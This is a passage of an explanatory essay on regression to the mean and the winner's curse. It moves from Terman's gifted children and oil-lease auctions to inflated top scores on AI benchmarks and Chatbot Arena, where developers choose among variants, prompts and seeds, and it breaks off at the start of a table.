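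The choice of average matters more here than it did for Terman's group. A 10-point increase in M raises the expected retest average by only 1 point when r is 0.9, but by 5 when r is 0.5. Gwern uses 110 because most of the pupils were Jewish and Gwern assumes the Jewish average is about that. The figure is not a measurement of the children who applied. The expected adult average is about 128 with an M of 100, and about 138 with an M of 110 and an r of 0.6.

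Gwern contrasts the elementary school with Hunter's high school, which tests applicants at about eleven and has many more well-known graduates. Gwern assumes the same starting average of 157 and an r of 0.95, and so expects those pupils to average about 154 as adults. But 0.95 is higher than Thorndike's figure for an immediate retest, so it can't be right for a gap of many years. Blanch and colleagues cite Scottish studies in which scores at eleven correlated at 0.73 to 0.78 with scores after seventy. With an r of 0.75, the expected average would be about 145. That is a much larger fall than Gwern expects, but still much smaller than the fall for children chosen at five.

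### The twin study

Blanch and colleagues had repeated scores for the same people, and they also had data on ordinary children, which Terman lacked. They used the Twins Early Development Study, which follows twins in the United Kingdom. Of the 11,119 children in their dataset, they selected the 1,580 who had scored above 115 at age seven. They report that only 16 percent of these children kept a high score.

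The paper reports that 16 percent still scored that high at age 16. News reports by Dolan (2025), in *Most children identified as gifted at age 7 do not maintain high…*, and Petrova (2026), in *Early giftedness rarely lasts into adulthood, large developmental study finds*, give the same age. RiotIQ's forum post about the study, *Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children*, instead gives the age as 21. The paper also reports the group's scores at 21, but the 16 percent figure is not from that age.

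The study also covers ordinary children, so we can test the retest formula against its published averages and correlations. The calculation below adjusts for slight differences in the tests' averages and spreads.

| Age | Average of all children | Correlation with score at 7 | High scorers' expected average | High scorers' actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 104 | | | 123 |
| 12 | 107 | 0.45 | 115 | 112 |
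| 16 | 104 | 0.41 | 111 | 110 |
| 21 | 103 | 0.45 | 111 | 110 |

The formula's prediction is 3 points too high at age 12 and within about a point at ages 16 and 21. The fall in the bright children's scores follows from how weakly all the children's scores correlate over time, so we don't need anything peculiar to bright children to explain it.

The 16 percent is harder to reconcile with these averages. If the high scorers averaged 110 at age 16 with a standard deviation of 14, about 36 percent of them should still have scored above 115. Blanch and colleagues also report that 8 percent of the children who scored between 99 and 115 at seven had moved into the high group by 16, but the average of 102 at 16 for all the children who started in that range implies about 18 percent. Both reported figures are a little under half of what the averages imply. The most likely explanation is that the percentages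 count everyone in the original groups, including children who didn't take the test at 16. If so, the share of retested children who kept their high scores was more than twice the reported 16 percent.

Much of the weak correlation may come from the tests. Participants took them by telephone at 7, on a website at 12 and 16, and as a computer game at 21, with different questions each time. Even between 16 and 21, scores correlated at only 0.65, lower than the Scottish figures for a gap of about sixty years. Ability is unlikely to change that much more in the late teens than over most of a lifetime, so measurement error and differences between the tests probably explain much of the fall.

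Regression to the mean also appears when people are selected by their later scores, as it did in Galton's families. Blanch and colleagues selected 388 people who scored above 120 at age 21 and found that their earlier scores had varied widely and had risen on average since age 12.

Blanch and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to genetics. Polygenic scores, which combine the small effects of many DNA variants, helped to predict whose test scores would rise or fall, while home life mattered little. But luck on the first test would produce the same pattern. Suppose two children both score 125 at seven and one has a much higher polygenic score. That child is more likely to have a true score near 125. The child with the lower polygenic score is more likely to have been lucky, and so should fall further even if neither child's ability changes. Each child's score regresses toward the average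 for similar children, which the polygenic score helps to estimate. The correlation between one of the polygenic scores and test results did rise, from 0.24 at age seven to 0.35 at 21. Genes may matter more as children grow up, or the later tests may have measured ability with less error.

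## Why the highest benchmark score is usually too high

Terman took every child who scored above a cutoff, but people who choose an AI system from a leaderboard usually take only the top one. This selection is more extreme, and the expected luck in a score grows with its distance from the average. The highest IQ in Terman's study was 200. With a correlation of 0.90 between the tests, the retest formula gives that child an expected second score of 190, a fall of 10 points, compared with an expected fall of 5 for the whole group.

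The highest score also tends to overstate the winner's true score by more when there are more competitors. In the game with ten fair coins, every player's true score is 5 heads. If ten people play, the highest score will average about 7.4 heads, which is 2.4 too high. If 1,000 people play, it will average about 9.6 heads, which is 4.6 too high.

### The luck in one score

Suppose an AI system has a true score of 78 percent. Its score on a benchmark will be a little above or below that, depending on which tasks the benchmark contains. The typical size of this error is the standard error:

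standard error of a pass rate = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the true score as a fraction and N is the number of tasks. Each task is scored 1 or 0, so its result has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over N independent tasks divides the variance by N. The square root of that, √(p(1 − p)/N), is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true score. For p = 0.78 and N = 500, it is 1.85 percentage points (pp). The system will solve 390 of the 500 tasks on average, but 381 or 399 would be quite ordinary.

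### The best of ten equal systems

Now suppose that ten systems all have a true score of 78 percent and all take the same 500-task benchmark. Any one of them has about a 16 percent chance of scoring more than one standard error too high. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 82 percent, and a system with that much luck is likely to finish first. The average amount by which the top score will be too high is:

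expected excess = √(p(1 − p)/N) × √(1 − ρ) × c_K

The last factor, c_K, is the expected maximum of K draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where K is the number of systems. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it as 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It is about 2 for 30 draws, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and about 2.5 for 100. It rises more and more slowly as K grows.

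The middle factor, √(1 − ρ), accounts for the systems taking the same test. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, every system scores too high, and this shared luck doesn't help any of them win. The correlation between the systems' scores, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the share of the variance in each system's error that comes from shared luck. The remaining 1 − ρ comes from the system's own luck, which therefore has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error. Only a system's own luck can lift it above the others. The shared part averages zero over many benchmarks, so it adds nothing to the expected excess.

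If the ten systems' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the expected excess is 1.85 × 1.54, or about 2.9 pp. The winner will score about 81 percent on average, although it would solve only 78 percent of tasks in general. If ρ is 0.6, the excess is about 1.8 pp. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and the real figure depends on the systems and the tasks. The top score will be above the winner's true score in more than 99 percent of such contests when the errors are unrelated, and in about 87 percent when ρ is 0.6.

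The same calculation gives the excess for other numbers of tasks and systems, again with p = 0.78 and ρ = 0.6:

| Equally good systems | 50 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 pp | 0.7 pp | 0.3 pp |
| 10 | 5.7 pp | 1.8 pp | 0.9 pp |
| 100 | 9.3 pp | 2.9 pp | 1.5 pp |

A benchmark needs four times as many tasks to halve the amount by which its highest score is too high. Comparing 100 systems instead of 10 raises this excess by about 60 percent, while cutting the tasks from 500 to 50 more than triples it.

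### Oil leases and the winner's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions for the right to drill for oil. The oil company Arco once won every lease it bid on in a sale, then had budget trouble for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco employees Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell had the job of preventing a repeat. They explained in a 1971 paper that each company bids based on its own estimate of how much oil a tract holds. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper in the journal Operations Research, supported this hypothesis with a mathematical model of such auctions and extended it to more general cases.

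In *The Winner's Curse*, the economist Richard Thaler (1988) reports that the winning bids in a 1969 sale of leases in Alaska totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million. The three engineers asked how a company should feel about winning against 50 rivals instead of two or three, and answered "Ill." More rivals raise the expected highest bid, just as more systems raise the expected top score on a leaderboard.

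An experiment with business students at Boston University shows how strong the effect can be. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' guesses of the value averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

It is less certain that oil companies overpaid. Thaler describes one study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, and another study of the same sales that used different assumptions and found a profit. Even in the second study, 12 of 18 bidders would have earned more by bidding less. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of the research, calls the effect's existence "hotly debated among economists". The question is hard to settle partly because bidders who know about the winner's curse can bid below their estimates to allow for it, so a profit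 doesn't prove that the estimates were right. Leaderboards usually show the top score as measured, with no such allowance.

Thaler distinguishes an auction winner who loses money from one who makes a smaller profit than expected. A top AI system is more like the second winner, because it may be very good but not quite as good as its score.

### Near-ties and clear leaders

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extends the argument from auctions to any decision in which someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the chosen option will, on average, be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average.

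Their proof compares the truly best system, B, with the system that has the highest score, W. W's score is at least as high as B's, but its true score is no higher, so the error in W's score must be at least as large as the error in B's. B is the best system however the scores turn out, so its errors average zero over many benchmarks, and W's errors must average zero or more. The proof assumes only that each system's scores are right on average, so the errors don't have to follow a bell curve or be unrelated to each other.

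The excess can be close to zero if one system is far ahead. Nearly always, that system will then win whether it is lucky or unlucky, and its good and bad luck will cancel. Smith and Winkler worked through a case with three options at equal distances from one another. Their 2006 paper gave excesses that were too small, because of an error in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* *"The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new ones. The table applies the corrected figures to three systems whose scores have a standard error of 1.85 pp and unrelated errors:

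| Gap between neighbouring true scores | Expected excess of the top score | Chance that the best system wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 pp | 33% |
| 1.85 pp | 1.0 pp | 73% |
| 3.7 pp | 0.4 pp | 92% |
| 5.55 pp | 0.1 pp | 98% |

With a gap of one standard error, the best system wins almost three times out of four, but the winning score is still one point too high. The original paper put the excess at less than half a point.

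The winner's curse is largest when a benchmark has few tasks and many systems of nearly equal ability, and when the random errors in their scores are mostly independent. It is smallest when one system is well ahead of the rest. Systems far below the leaders have little effect on it because they have almost no chance of winning. A leaderboard with 200 entries may therefore have a smaller winner's curse than one with ten if only two of the 200 are close to the top.

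### An audit of 14 leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this excess for real leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?* (SOTA stands for "state of the art", meaning the best result so far). They examined 14 benchmarks from five families. The SWE-bench family tests whether systems can fix software problems, and Tau2-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. LiveBench tests coding, language and instruction following, while AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use an AI judge to grade written answers. The researchers repeatedly drew random tasks from each benchmark and ranked the systems again to estimate how much chance had raised the top score.

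| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Estimated excess | Systems in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.1 pp | 5 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.9 pp | 19 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.2 pp | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.2 pp | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 1.1 pp | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.9 pp | 4 |
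| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.5 pp | 9 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.1 pp | 1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.9 pp | 4 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.8% | 1.1 pp | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.9 pp | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5% | 0.6 pp | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.5 pp | 3 |
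| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.1 pp | 2 |

The estimates run from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench to 3.86 on LiveBench Instruction Following, and seven are above 1 point. The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest estimates. Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench scores have small estimates for their number of tasks because each has a clear leader. When Xu and colleagues redrew the tasks, the same system came first about 94 percent of the time on Telecom and 99 percent on the pooled LiveBench.

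The last column counts the systems that the benchmark can't clearly separate from the leader. For each system, Xu and colleagues took the middle 80 percent of the ranks it received when they redrew the tasks. They put neighbouring systems in the same tier if these ranges overlapped. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the leading tier had more than one system.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 software projects. Each entry combines a language model with software that lets it work on code. On 27 February 2026, two entries, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, shared first place with 79.2 percent, or 396 tasks. The third entry had solved 394. Xu and colleagues estimate that chance had raised the leaders' scores by 0.90 percentage points, or between four and five tasks, and put their corrected score at 78.3 percent. The 0.90 is an average over the two tied places, and the estimate for first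 place alone is 1.12 points. The two leaders came first in about 30 percent and 29 percent of the redrawn rankings, and the third entry in 26 percent.

The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025. The median rise was 0.8 pp, or four tasks, and seven of the 13 were smaller than 0.90 pp. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers who claim a record should lead by more than the estimated excess. This is a useful but imprecise test, because the previous record was also the highest of several noisy scores and so was probably too high as well. A rise can also be compared with how much two equally good systems would typically differ by chance. With true scores near 79 percent, 500 tasks and a ρ of 0.6, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.6 pp, twice the median rise. By this measure, most of the rises are too small to show that the new system was better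 than the old one. The 13 rises together are much stronger evidence of progress than any single one.

The size of the leading tier depends on Xu and colleagues' choices. Using 95 percent of each system's ranks instead of 80 expands it from 13 systems to 24. If tasks from the same software project tend to be easy or hard together, it shrinks to four, but the estimated excess for first place barely changes, from 1.12 to 1.16 pp. On Tau2 Telecom, the estimate rises from 0.18 to 1.05 pp if tasks of the same type tend to be easy or hard together, but there are only three types, so neither figure is reliable.

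The estimates may also be too low. They depend on how many tasks Xu and colleagues drew each time, a number they fixed before they looked at the results. The five smaller numbers they tried afterwards all gave a larger excess on every benchmark, up to 1.91 percentage points for first place on SWE-bench Verified. But for the clear leaders on Telecom and the pooled LiveBench, their simulations favour the smaller estimates.

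Adding tasks would reduce the problem but would be expensive. Xu and colleagues calculate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to bring the expected excess in the top score down to 1 percentage point, about 2,500 for 0.5 points and about 63,000 for 0.1 points. Keeping the tasks secret can prevent contamination, but systems would still be tested on a limited sample, and the luckiest of several similar systems would still tend to come first.

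All these estimates cover only luck in the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues used results that others had published, so they could not measure how much a score would change if the same system repeated the tasks or a judge regraded its answers. They also note that contamination, repeated submissions tuned to the benchmark and selective reporting can raise scores in ways their method doesn't correct. The method also can't show whether the tasks resemble the work a user has in mind.

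### Is the average score enough for a practical choice?

The winner's curse may not matter in practice to a buyer who only has to pick one system. If all the systems took the same test, the one with the highest average score is normally still the most likely to be the best, and lowering every leader's score by a point would not change the order. In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar point about decisions in general. He writes that the curse makes people over-optimistic about what their choice will bring, but the choice itself need not be bad.

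This reply works well for near-ties. Xu and colleagues describe two systems with true scores of 50.0 and 50.5 percent on a 500-task benchmark. The worse system wins 43 percent of the time, but a buyer who always picks the winner gets a system that is, on average, only 0.22 pp worse than the better one. The winning score averages about 1.25 pp too high. If the true scores are 10 pp apart, the better system almost always wins and the excess is less than 0.01 pp.

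The reply is weaker when the buyer uses the score itself as well as the ranking. Suppose a firm knows from long experience that its present system solves 78 percent of its tasks. It looks at ten new systems, each with a true score of 78 percent. With 500 tasks and a ρ of 0.6, the best of the ten will score nearly 80 percent on average, and the firm may pay for a switch that gains it nothing. Similarly, a firm that needs a system to solve at least 79 percent of tasks could choose one that falls short.

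Taking the highest score can also be the wrong choice if some scores contain more luck than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins are inside. One box is labeled 50, and that number is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by a random amount of up to 19. In the reader's example, five of the nine labels are above 50, and the highest is 60. Anyone who takes the box labeled 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50. This problem is less common on a leaderboard, where systems normally take the same tasks, but a buyer who compares one system's score on 50 tasks with another's on 500 faces the same risk.

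Average scores can also hide differences that matter to a particular buyer. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, YongKyung Oh (2026) argues that averages help identify good systems but don't justify claims of general superiority. Oh compared pairs of leading systems on ten leaderboards, in fields from language to time-series forecasting, and applied three tests to the system with the better average. Its lead had to be more than negligible relative to how much the gap varied across the parts of the benchmark, such as subjects or datasets. It also had to win on more than 60 percent of the parts and stay ahead when any fifth of them was removed. On six of the ten leaderboards, more than half the pairs failed at least one test. The share ranged from 39 percent on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, to 75 percent on one of the forecasting leaderboards.

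On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten systems. They were about as common when Oh used only seven subjects as when Oh used all 57. This doesn't contradict the rule that more tasks reduce the winner's curse, because Oh's tests partly measure how systems' relative strengths vary by subject. If one system is better at law and another at chemistry, adding questions to each subject won't remove that difference.

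Oh gives the example of someone who needs a chemistry tutor and chooses the system with the best overall MMLU score, but it turns out to be weak in chemistry. Comparing the systems on chemistry questions alone would address this, but there are far fewer of those, so luck would raise the top score more. With 100 questions, ten equally good systems, a true score of 78 percent and a ρ of 0.6, the winner's score would be about 4 percentage points too high on average, more than twice the excess with 500 tasks.

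## Choices made before a score is published

Developers often compare many versions of a system before submitting the best one to a leaderboard. If they compared the versions on the benchmark's own tasks, the submitted score is the highest of several noisy scores, so it is probably too high even before the leaderboard ranks it against others.

The number of versions grows quickly because the choices multiply. A developer who tries five copies of a model from different stages of training, each with four prompts and three settings, has 60 combinations to choose from. If every combination has a true score of 78 percent and ρ is 0.6 as before, the best of the 60 will score about 2.7 percentage points too high on average on a 500-task benchmark. A rival with the same true score who tried only one combination has no such advantage, and the leaderboard shows just one score for each developer.

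Comparing versions doesn't inflate the reported score if the developer chooses a version on one set of tasks and reports its score on another. Luck on the first set may help a version win, but it doesn't carry over to the second. Choosing this way can also raise the true score, because some versions really are better. The second set must be held out, meaning that its tasks played no part in building, tuning or choosing the system. The tasks stop being held out once someone acts on the results, for example by scoring ten versions on them and submitting the best.

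### Checkpoints and model updates

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints. They also train several final versions in slightly different ways. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer typically ends up with several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one becomes the official model.

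Checkpoints from the same training run tend to make the same mistakes, so most of the chance error in their scores is shared. If the correlation between their chance errors (ρ) is 0.9, the best of 20 equally good checkpoints will score about 1.1 points too high on a 500-task benchmark. If ρ is 0.6, it will score about 2.2 points too high.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured the results of the same kind of choice in medicine. The models make predictions from tables of data and are simpler than language models. Most are built from decision trees. A search tries many changes to the current model and picks the one that scores highest on validation data, which the developer sets aside for such comparisons. The usual rule then accepts the change if it beats the current model on those same data. Sunaryono scored every accepted change again on data the search had not used, and called it a false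 improvement if it did no better than the old model.

On 12 clinical tasks, 20 percent of the accepted changes were false improvements, and the share ranged from 12.5 to 25.6 percent across all five collections of tasks in the study. Among changes that had gained half a point or less on the validation data, 38 to 64 percent were false improvements, compared with 0 to 4 percent of those that had gained more than two points.

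The high share of false improvements among small gains somewhat overstates the harm. Sunaryono counted ties as false improvements, and luck affects the second score too, so a change that helps only slightly can easily look useless. The clinical tests also used past records, so no patient's care depended on them. Still, a hospital that followed the usual rule would sometimes replace a working model with one that was no better.

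Sunaryono also tried a stricter rule, which involved choosing a change on two thirds of the data, testing it on the remaining third, and repeating this until each third was used for testing. Sunaryono accepted the change only if the gain was clearly larger than chance would produce. On the clinical tasks, this cut false improvements from 20 percent to zero. The evidence is limited, because the 12 clinical tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction was not statistically clear when the analysis allowed for differences between sources.

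### Repeated runs

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a computer makes, either while training a model or while the model writes an answer. Changing only the seed can change the score. If a developer runs a system on a benchmark with ten different seeds and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. Reporting the average of the ten avoids this.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 1,001 law questions to Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They used five different prompts and had the model answer each question ten times with each prompt. In 11.6 percent of the question-prompt combinations, the model was right on some attempts and wrong on others.

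At that rate, the score with any one prompt should vary between runs by a standard deviation of at most about half a point, so the best of ten runs would be at most about 0.8 points too high. On a benchmark with 100 questions instead of 1,001, it could be about 2.6 points too high.

### Prompts and agent software

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score, and so can the agent software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Developers can now search for good prompts automatically, using a program that writes or samples many candidates, scores them on example questions and keeps the best.

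Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of search with 11 small open-weight models, which anyone can download. They tested the models on the mathematics and law sections of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They used random search and DSPy, a program that has the model itself write candidate instructions. They ran each method with four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process), for a total of 176 combinations of model, subject, method and budget.

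Each search used 100 questions and produced a shortlist of ten configurations for random search or six for DSPy. The researchers then scored the whole shortlist on a separate set of more than 1,000 questions. This is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem if a developer reports the highest of these scores, because the developer has then used the same questions both to choose the configuration and to score it.

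The researchers compared that highest score with a reference value, a weighted average of the shortlist's scores that gives better configurations more weight. With their settings the weights are almost equal. A configuration that scores 40 percent gets only about 10 percent more weight than one that scores 30 percent, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. They also tried an honest alternative, which picks the winner on half of the questions, scores it on the other half and averages the results over ten random splits. The table shows how far each figure was above the reference:

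| Subject and search method | Highest score on the shortlist | Chosen on one half, scored on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 pp | 2.25 pp |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 pp | 0.67 pp |
| Law, random search | 1.90 pp | 1.17 pp |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 pp | 0.08 pp |
| Average | 1.85 pp | 1.04 pp |

The highest score was above the reference in all four rows, but only part of the difference is luck. The best configuration on a shortlist should be better than the average one, and the second column shows that the chosen configuration kept an average lead of 1.04 points on questions that were not used to choose it. Luck therefore accounts for at most about 0.8 points, and probably less, because choosing on only half of the questions will sometimes pick a slightly worse configuration.

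In a later analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated what the winning configuration would score on new questions and found that the highest score was only 0.22 points above that estimate. This gap is probably an underestimate, because the calculation treats observed scores as true scores and so counts any luck that helped a configuration win as ability. The true gap is probably between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

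What the highest score is judged against matters to a developer who wants to know whether tuning beat the model's default prompt. The highest score gave the right answer in 109 of the 176 cases when judged against the reference, and in 165 when judged against the winning configuration's estimated score on new questions. The second comparison matters more to someone who plans to use the winning configuration rather than a typical one from the shortlist.

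Zhang and colleagues then simulated how the excess grows with the number of attempts. Every configuration had a true score of about 59.6 percent, and the benchmark had 500 questions. One developer tried between 3 and 50 configurations, while a rival always tried 3. Each reported its best score.

| Configurations tried | Average excess of the best score | How often it beat the rival |
|---|---|---|
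| 3 | 1.5 pp | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 pp | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 pp | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 pp | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 pp | 94% |

A developer who tries 50 configurations will almost always score higher than an equally good rival who tries three. When the two developers used different questions, the one with more attempts still scored higher between 71 and 88 percent of the time.

The real searches did not show this steady growth. For random search in mathematics, the highest score's lead over the reference fell from 5.2 points with the smallest budget to 2.1 with the largest. In the other three groups, the lead changed much less. One reason is that a larger budget did not lengthen the shortlist, so the final selection was never made from more than ten candidates.

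For Qwen2.5-7B, the reference also rose from 21.3 to 31.9 percent as the search budget grew, while the highest score stayed between 32 and 33 percent. The larger search removed weak configurations from the shortlist, which narrowed the gap between the reference and the highest score but did not reduce how much of the highest score was due to luck.

A developer who changes agent software after seeing which of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks it failed, and then reports a score on all 500, has used the same tasks to choose the changes and to score the result.

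### Effort settings

Many recent models let users set how much work the model does before it answers. If a developer tries every setting and reports the best score, the choice depends partly on luck, especially if the settings perform about equally well. A developer who always reports the highest setting avoids this problem, but the score is then for a slower and more expensive service than many customers will use.

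Zhang and colleagues tested something similar with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Qwen3-8B wrote two programs for each of 164 programming tasks at each of 18 temperatures, 5,904 programs in all. In each trial, the researchers picked the ten temperatures that scored best on 100 of the tasks, then reported the highest score that any of the ten achieved on the other 64. On average, that score was 2.6 or 2.7 points above the reference, depending on the budget.

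Choosing the temperature on one half of the 64 tasks and scoring it on the other half eliminated the 2.6-point lead. The average result ranged from 0.5 points below the reference to 0.1 above it, depending on the budget and the number of splits. Nearly all of the lead was therefore luck, unlike the lead of the best prompts in mathematics. A small real advantage could have gone unnoticed, because 32 tasks are too few to pick out a slightly better temperature.

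### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

Singh and colleagues found that the site let some developers test several unreleased variants at once under code names and publish only the one they preferred. To count these variants, they collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for tasks with images. They found no private variants from university laboratories.

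These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Several that the researchers traced to the site's own operators gave their name as ChatGPT. Meta was also preparing a release during those three months, so it may not usually test so many more variants than other companies do. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The researchers used simulations to estimate how much a developer gains from publishing the best of many variants. They generated votes for a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the highest rating as the number of variants grew. The paper reports conflicting gains, about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points for ten in a summary. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several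 variants and publish the best.

The simulated variants seem to differ in real quality, so some of the gain comes from finding a better model. To isolate the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. If this is a 95 percent margin, the higher-rated of two identical copies would be rated about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-rated of 27 about 22 points too high.

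The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. A gap that large probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

The site's operators rejected the study's conclusions. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they write that they have had rules for pre-release testing since March 2024, and that a future policy will state that every developer may test several variants, within the site's capacity. They also argue that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new users vote. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they defend the tests as a way for developers to learn which variant people like best.

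The argument about new votes is right about luck. If a variant's rating is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, it will be only about 10 points too high after another 2,000, and about 2 points too high after 18,000 more. The rating regresses to the mean as it accumulates votes that played no part in the choice. But LMArena used to publish a rating once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, so the rating at launch still contained most of the luck.

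New votes also can't correct a rating if the developer releases a different model from the one people voted on, as happened with Llama 4. In April 2025 the operators wrote that the version of Llama 4 Maverick they had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly released version to the site. Arena's rules, updated in April 2026, require a developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release (Arena, 2026). A developer can meet this requirement even if it chose that model as the best of many variants.

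Each contest in a private test also shows the developer what visitors ask, a benefit that new votes would not remove. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of requests they could collect rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Some requests recur, and 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025.

The researchers tested how useful such data could be by training three copies of a model. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests selected from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The copy that got 70 percent of its training examples from the site won 49.9 percent of comparisons, while the copy trained without any won 23.5 percent. Their MMLU scores barely differed, at 65.9 and 66.5 percent respectively. A gain of this kind should last as new votes arrive, because new visitors ask similar questions,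 but it is little evidence of the model's ability elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every variant's score and limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants, for example three at a time. With the margins of error from their experiment, the best score among three identical variants would be about 9 points too high, compared with 22 points for the best of 27.

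### Which benchmarks to report

After all these choices, a developer decides which results to publish, having already seen the scores. Which benchmarks appear therefore depends on how the system scored. Each published score may be accurate for the tasks it covers, but the set as a whole favours the developer's system.

Suppose two equally good systems take ten benchmarks of 500 tasks each. A given system will finish ahead on at least three about 95 percent of the time. If its developer reports only the three benchmarks where it did best relative to the other system, it will appear to lead by an average of about 1.7 points, again assuming true scores near 79 percent and a ρ of 0.6.

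Oh cites work by Roque and colleagues on time-series forecasting, in which most methods could falsely appear superior if researchers chose which datasets to report. The temptation is widespread. Oh found that at major AI conferences, often more than 30 percent of papers claim state-of-the-art results in their abstracts.

A developer can avoid this problem by naming the benchmarks before running them and reporting every result. Sunaryono did something similar by fixing the datasets and the standard for success before each run. No outside body registered these plans, so readers have to rely on the study's own time records.

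### Terman's separate tests

Terman also chose in stages, but he mostly used a different measure at each: teachers' nominations, a group test, then the shortened and full Stanford-Binet. Lucky guesses on the group test added no points to the Stanford-Binet score, so only luck on the Stanford-Binet itself could inflate a child's recorded IQ.

Regression to the mean would have been a much larger problem for Terman if he had let each child take the Stanford-Binet ten times and recorded the best result. A child with a true score of 133 has about an 8 percent chance of reaching 140 on one attempt, assuming a reliability of 0.90, a standard deviation of 16 and no benefit from practice. With ten attempts, the chance is about 58 percent, and the best score averages nearly 141. A developer who tries ten versions of an AI system on the benchmark itself and submits the best one does much the same thing.

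The shortened Stanford-Binet may have been a partial exception, since its questions came from the full test. If examiners carried a child's answers over to the full test, a lucky guess could have helped the child twice. An AI developer makes a similar mistake by tuning prompts on 100 of a benchmark's questions and then reporting a score on the whole benchmark.

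## What happens when high-scoring AI systems are tested again

Terman had to ask whether his children's abilities had changed between the two tests. An AI model doesn't change between tests unless the developer swaps in a new version under the same name, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed after release. If its score falls on a second test, the cause lies in the test, the run or the set-up (the prompt, agent software and computing resources around the model).

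Regression to the mean also needs fresh luck. A system that gives the same answers to the same questions will get the same score again, however lucky the first one was. In terms of the retest formula, r is 1 and the system keeps its whole lead. There are three kinds of retest, and each redraws a different part of the first score:

| Second test | Luck in the run | Luck in the choice of tasks | Gain from leaked questions | Gain from suiting the benchmark's style |
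|---|---|---|---|---|
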